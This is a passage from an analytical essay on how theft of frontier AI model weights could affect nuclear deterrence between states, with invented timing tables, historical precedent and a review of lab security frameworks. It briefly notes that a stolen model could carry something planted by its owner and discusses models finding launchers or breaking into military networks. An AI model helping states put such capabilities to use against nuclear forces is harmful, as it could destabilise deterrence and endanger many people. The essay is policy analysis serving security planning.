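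Stealing the weights doesn't give a state satellites, microphones, missiles or trained crews. It normally doesn't give it classified data either, but if a navy had trained a version of the model on its secret sonar recordings, the weights would carry some of what the model had learned from them. A threatened state might value that version most, because it could test recordings of its own submarines and find out which submarines its rival could probably hear.

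A stolen model also starts to go out of date immediately. If the thief's own laboratories would have matched the model L months after the leader trained it, and the theft comes d months after training, then

months saved = L − d

China lags by seven months on average, so stealing a model's weights after one month would save it six months, and later thefts would save less. Knowing how to build the next model could help for longer. Pimpale suspects that American laboratories stay close to one another in capability largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. A state that recruited a few of those researchers might gain less at first than one that stole the weights, but it could keep up better afterwards.

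### What different thieves could do

A nuclear state that feared for its own forces would use the stolen model to look for its own weaknesses. It could search its command network for flaws, test its camouflage and look for habits that reveal where its launchers are. The theft would end the leader's period of advantage, or at least shorten it, if the state had needed a model this good to protect its forces, but it would change very little if camouflage netting and moving the launchers more often would have been enough.

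Such a state would probably move more slowly than it wanted to. Pimpale expects Russia to avoid relying on another country's AI for military work because of the security risk. A stolen model's owner could also have planted something in it. Secret repairs also don't deter an attacker who doesn't know about them, so the thief would have to show that its forces were safe again without revealing how it had learned of the danger.

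If the thief can attack as well as defend, the stolen weights may create another period of vulnerability. The leader keeps its advantage, but the thief can now search for the leader's weapons too, so both have a reason to strike first. The danger depends on the thief's existing arsenal. China has too few warheads to send two to each American silo, let alone to blanket large areas of ocean where submarines might be. Russia has enough for the silos but would probably fail to destroy American submarines in the open Atlantic and Pacific. Pimpale adds that an attack on the United States might bring in the British and French arsenals under NATO's mutual defence clause.

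A smaller nuclear state may have more to fear from this kind of theft than the United States does. If China used a stolen American model to search for Indian launchers, it would gain a temporary advantage over India, which had no part in the AI race.

North Korea has almost no satellites to search with and far too few warheads to disarm a large nuclear power, so a stolen model would leave the windows between the major powers unchanged. North Korea might still use the model to repair some of its own networks and make its launchers' movements less predictable. Such a state could also use the model to break into a foreign command system, which might start a panic even though the thief could not exploit it. Or it could sell the weights to a better-equipped country, or lose them to one.

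If a rival steals the model after the leader has fielded its capability, the leader still has that capability. The theft's effect depends on what the rival must do to counter it. Suppose the leader's software has been tracking the rival's launchers since month three, and the rival steals the model in month six. If the rival can use the model to find and change the habits that give its launchers away within three months, the window closes in month nine. If the rival needs quieter submarines, the theft hardly affects the window. Even with John Walker's secrets, the Soviet navy needed well over a decade to quieten its submarines.

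In this last situation, a stolen document may be more useful than the stolen model. The weights of a general-purpose model don't show what a government is using it for, but a single memo stating that satellites can now follow mobile launchers would be enough to make the launchers' owner move them differently within days. Pimpale notes that espionage does less damage to a declared capability than to a secret one.

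### The same theft after one month and after twelve

The effect of a theft also depends on what the leader is building. All figures in the table below are invented, and every date counts from the day the leader finishes training the model. The leader keeps the model private, so the rival would need 18 months to build an equivalent. The rival can't repair its forces without a model that good.

One capability is software that finds launchers in existing satellite images. The leader needs three months to put it to use, and the rival needs three months with the model to make its launchers hard to find again. The second is a new satellite network, which takes the leader four years to put in place. To counter the network, the rival needs a year with the model to design and build decoys and shelters.

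| | No theft | Theft in month 1 | Theft in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: leader ready | month 3 | month 3 | month 3 |
| Software: rival's forces safe again | month 21 | month 4 | month 15 |
| **Software: window** | **18 months** | **1 month** | **12 months** |
| Satellites: leader ready | month 48 | month 48 | month 48 |
| Satellites: rival's forces safe again | month 30 | month 13 | month 24 |
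| **Satellites: window** | **none** | **none** | **none** |

Delaying the theft by eleven months lengthens the software window by eleven months. The delay doesn't help the satellite network, because even a rival that steals nothing is ready long before the network is.

The timing of the theft also matters less if a thief that wants to attack has to build satellites first. If it already had its own stock of images, it would need another three months of work, so an early theft would let it search for the leader's launchers in month 4 and a late one in month 15. If it had to build the satellites as well, it would be ready in month 49 or month 60, and the leader would have watched the satellite launches either way.

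If the lag is seven months instead of 18, the rival has its own equivalent model by month 7 and safe forces by month 10. Without a theft, the software window lasts seven months. A theft in month 1 still cuts it to one month, but a theft in month 12 would gain the rival nothing because it already has an equivalent model. At today's public lags, the leader therefore has most to lose from a theft in the first six months after training.

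### When a theft might restore deterrence

The longer the leader has exclusive access to the model, the longer its rival is exposed. If the rival steals the model early and uses it only to protect its forces, mutual deterrence returns sooner than it would have with better security at the laboratory.

The closest precedent is the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, gave Moscow detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union copied it for its first device, tested in 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage ended the American monopoly a year or two early. This did not clearly make the world safer. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of the test, and some historians think the bomb had made him bolder.

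A newer argument extends Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about preventive war to the security of AI models. If the best models were so well protected that a frightened government lost hope of stealing them, it could turn to something worse than theft, such as war.

The objections seem stronger, with good reason, to most people who want weights guarded. A laboratory can't choose who steals from it. A state can use the same weights to repair its own command network or to attack another state's, and the thief may do both. No one can recall a stolen copy. If each holder of a model has a 10 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak rises to 27 per cent with three holders. The same model could also help people without nuclear weapons attack hospitals or power grids.

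The other serious objection is fear of pre-emption. A leader that discovers a theft knows its advantage will soon end. In the software example, it would learn in month 1 that its window will last only from month 3 to month 4. That could tempt it to rush an untested system into use, or to make demands while it still can. A leader that only suspects a theft might do the same even if none had happened. The thief, knowing this, would have a reason to raise its alert level before it finished its repairs.

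A government that wanted to leave its rival's deterrent intact would have less dangerous options than leaving its model easy to steal. It could refuse to use the model against nuclear forces, though the rival would have trouble verifying that. It could even warn the rival about a flaw in the rival's command network. The warning would reveal that someone had been looking for flaws, but it would help only the country that received it.

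### When weights need the strongest protection

RAND's main study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five levels of security. The third level should stop criminal groups and many insiders. The fourth should stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and the fifth should stop most operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Nevo and colleagues judged that the fifth level was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security community. A model that could help expose a rival's nuclear forces would presumably be a top-priority target.

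Laboratories decide how much protection a model gets partly through their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the precautions for each. In 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and Google DeepMind's covered those areas along with hacking and a few others. None of these versions set a threshold for the loss of a rival's second-strike capability. Where they mentioned nuclear weapons, the concern was that a model might help someone build one.

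The closest thing to such a threshold is OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking, which GPT-6 Astra has now received. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, not just before release. That timing makes sense because a rival would want such a capability most in its first few months. Google DeepMind's framework tied its thresholds to RAND's security levels. It recommended level four for a model that could fully automate AI research, but only level two for one that substantially helped with weapons of mass destruction. The security standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

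A threshold for nuclear deterrence would have to depend on more than the model's score. The same model is more dangerous in a country that already has the satellites, submarines and accurate warheads to use it with. The danger also depends on whether using the model's help requires new hardware. If a model could find launchers in old satellite images or break into isolated military networks, a theft in its first month could change the nuclear balance within the same year. A model that only designed a better interceptor would take much longer to change it, and a rival might learn nearly as much from the interceptor's published budget as from the weights.

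The company usually couldn't complete this assessment alone, because it wouldn't know what its government can already see or hear. Government testers would have to run the model on classified images and recordings, which would create another copy of the model to protect.

A company would have to start improving security well before such a test came back positive. Hacking ability on AISI's hardest simulated network jumped within a single model generation, and a company can train a new generation in months but may need years to reach RAND's top level of security. It could relax that protection once an open-weight model can do the same job, because guarding the older model's weights would then achieve very little. The money would be better spent protecting the classified images and recordings, which nobody can download.
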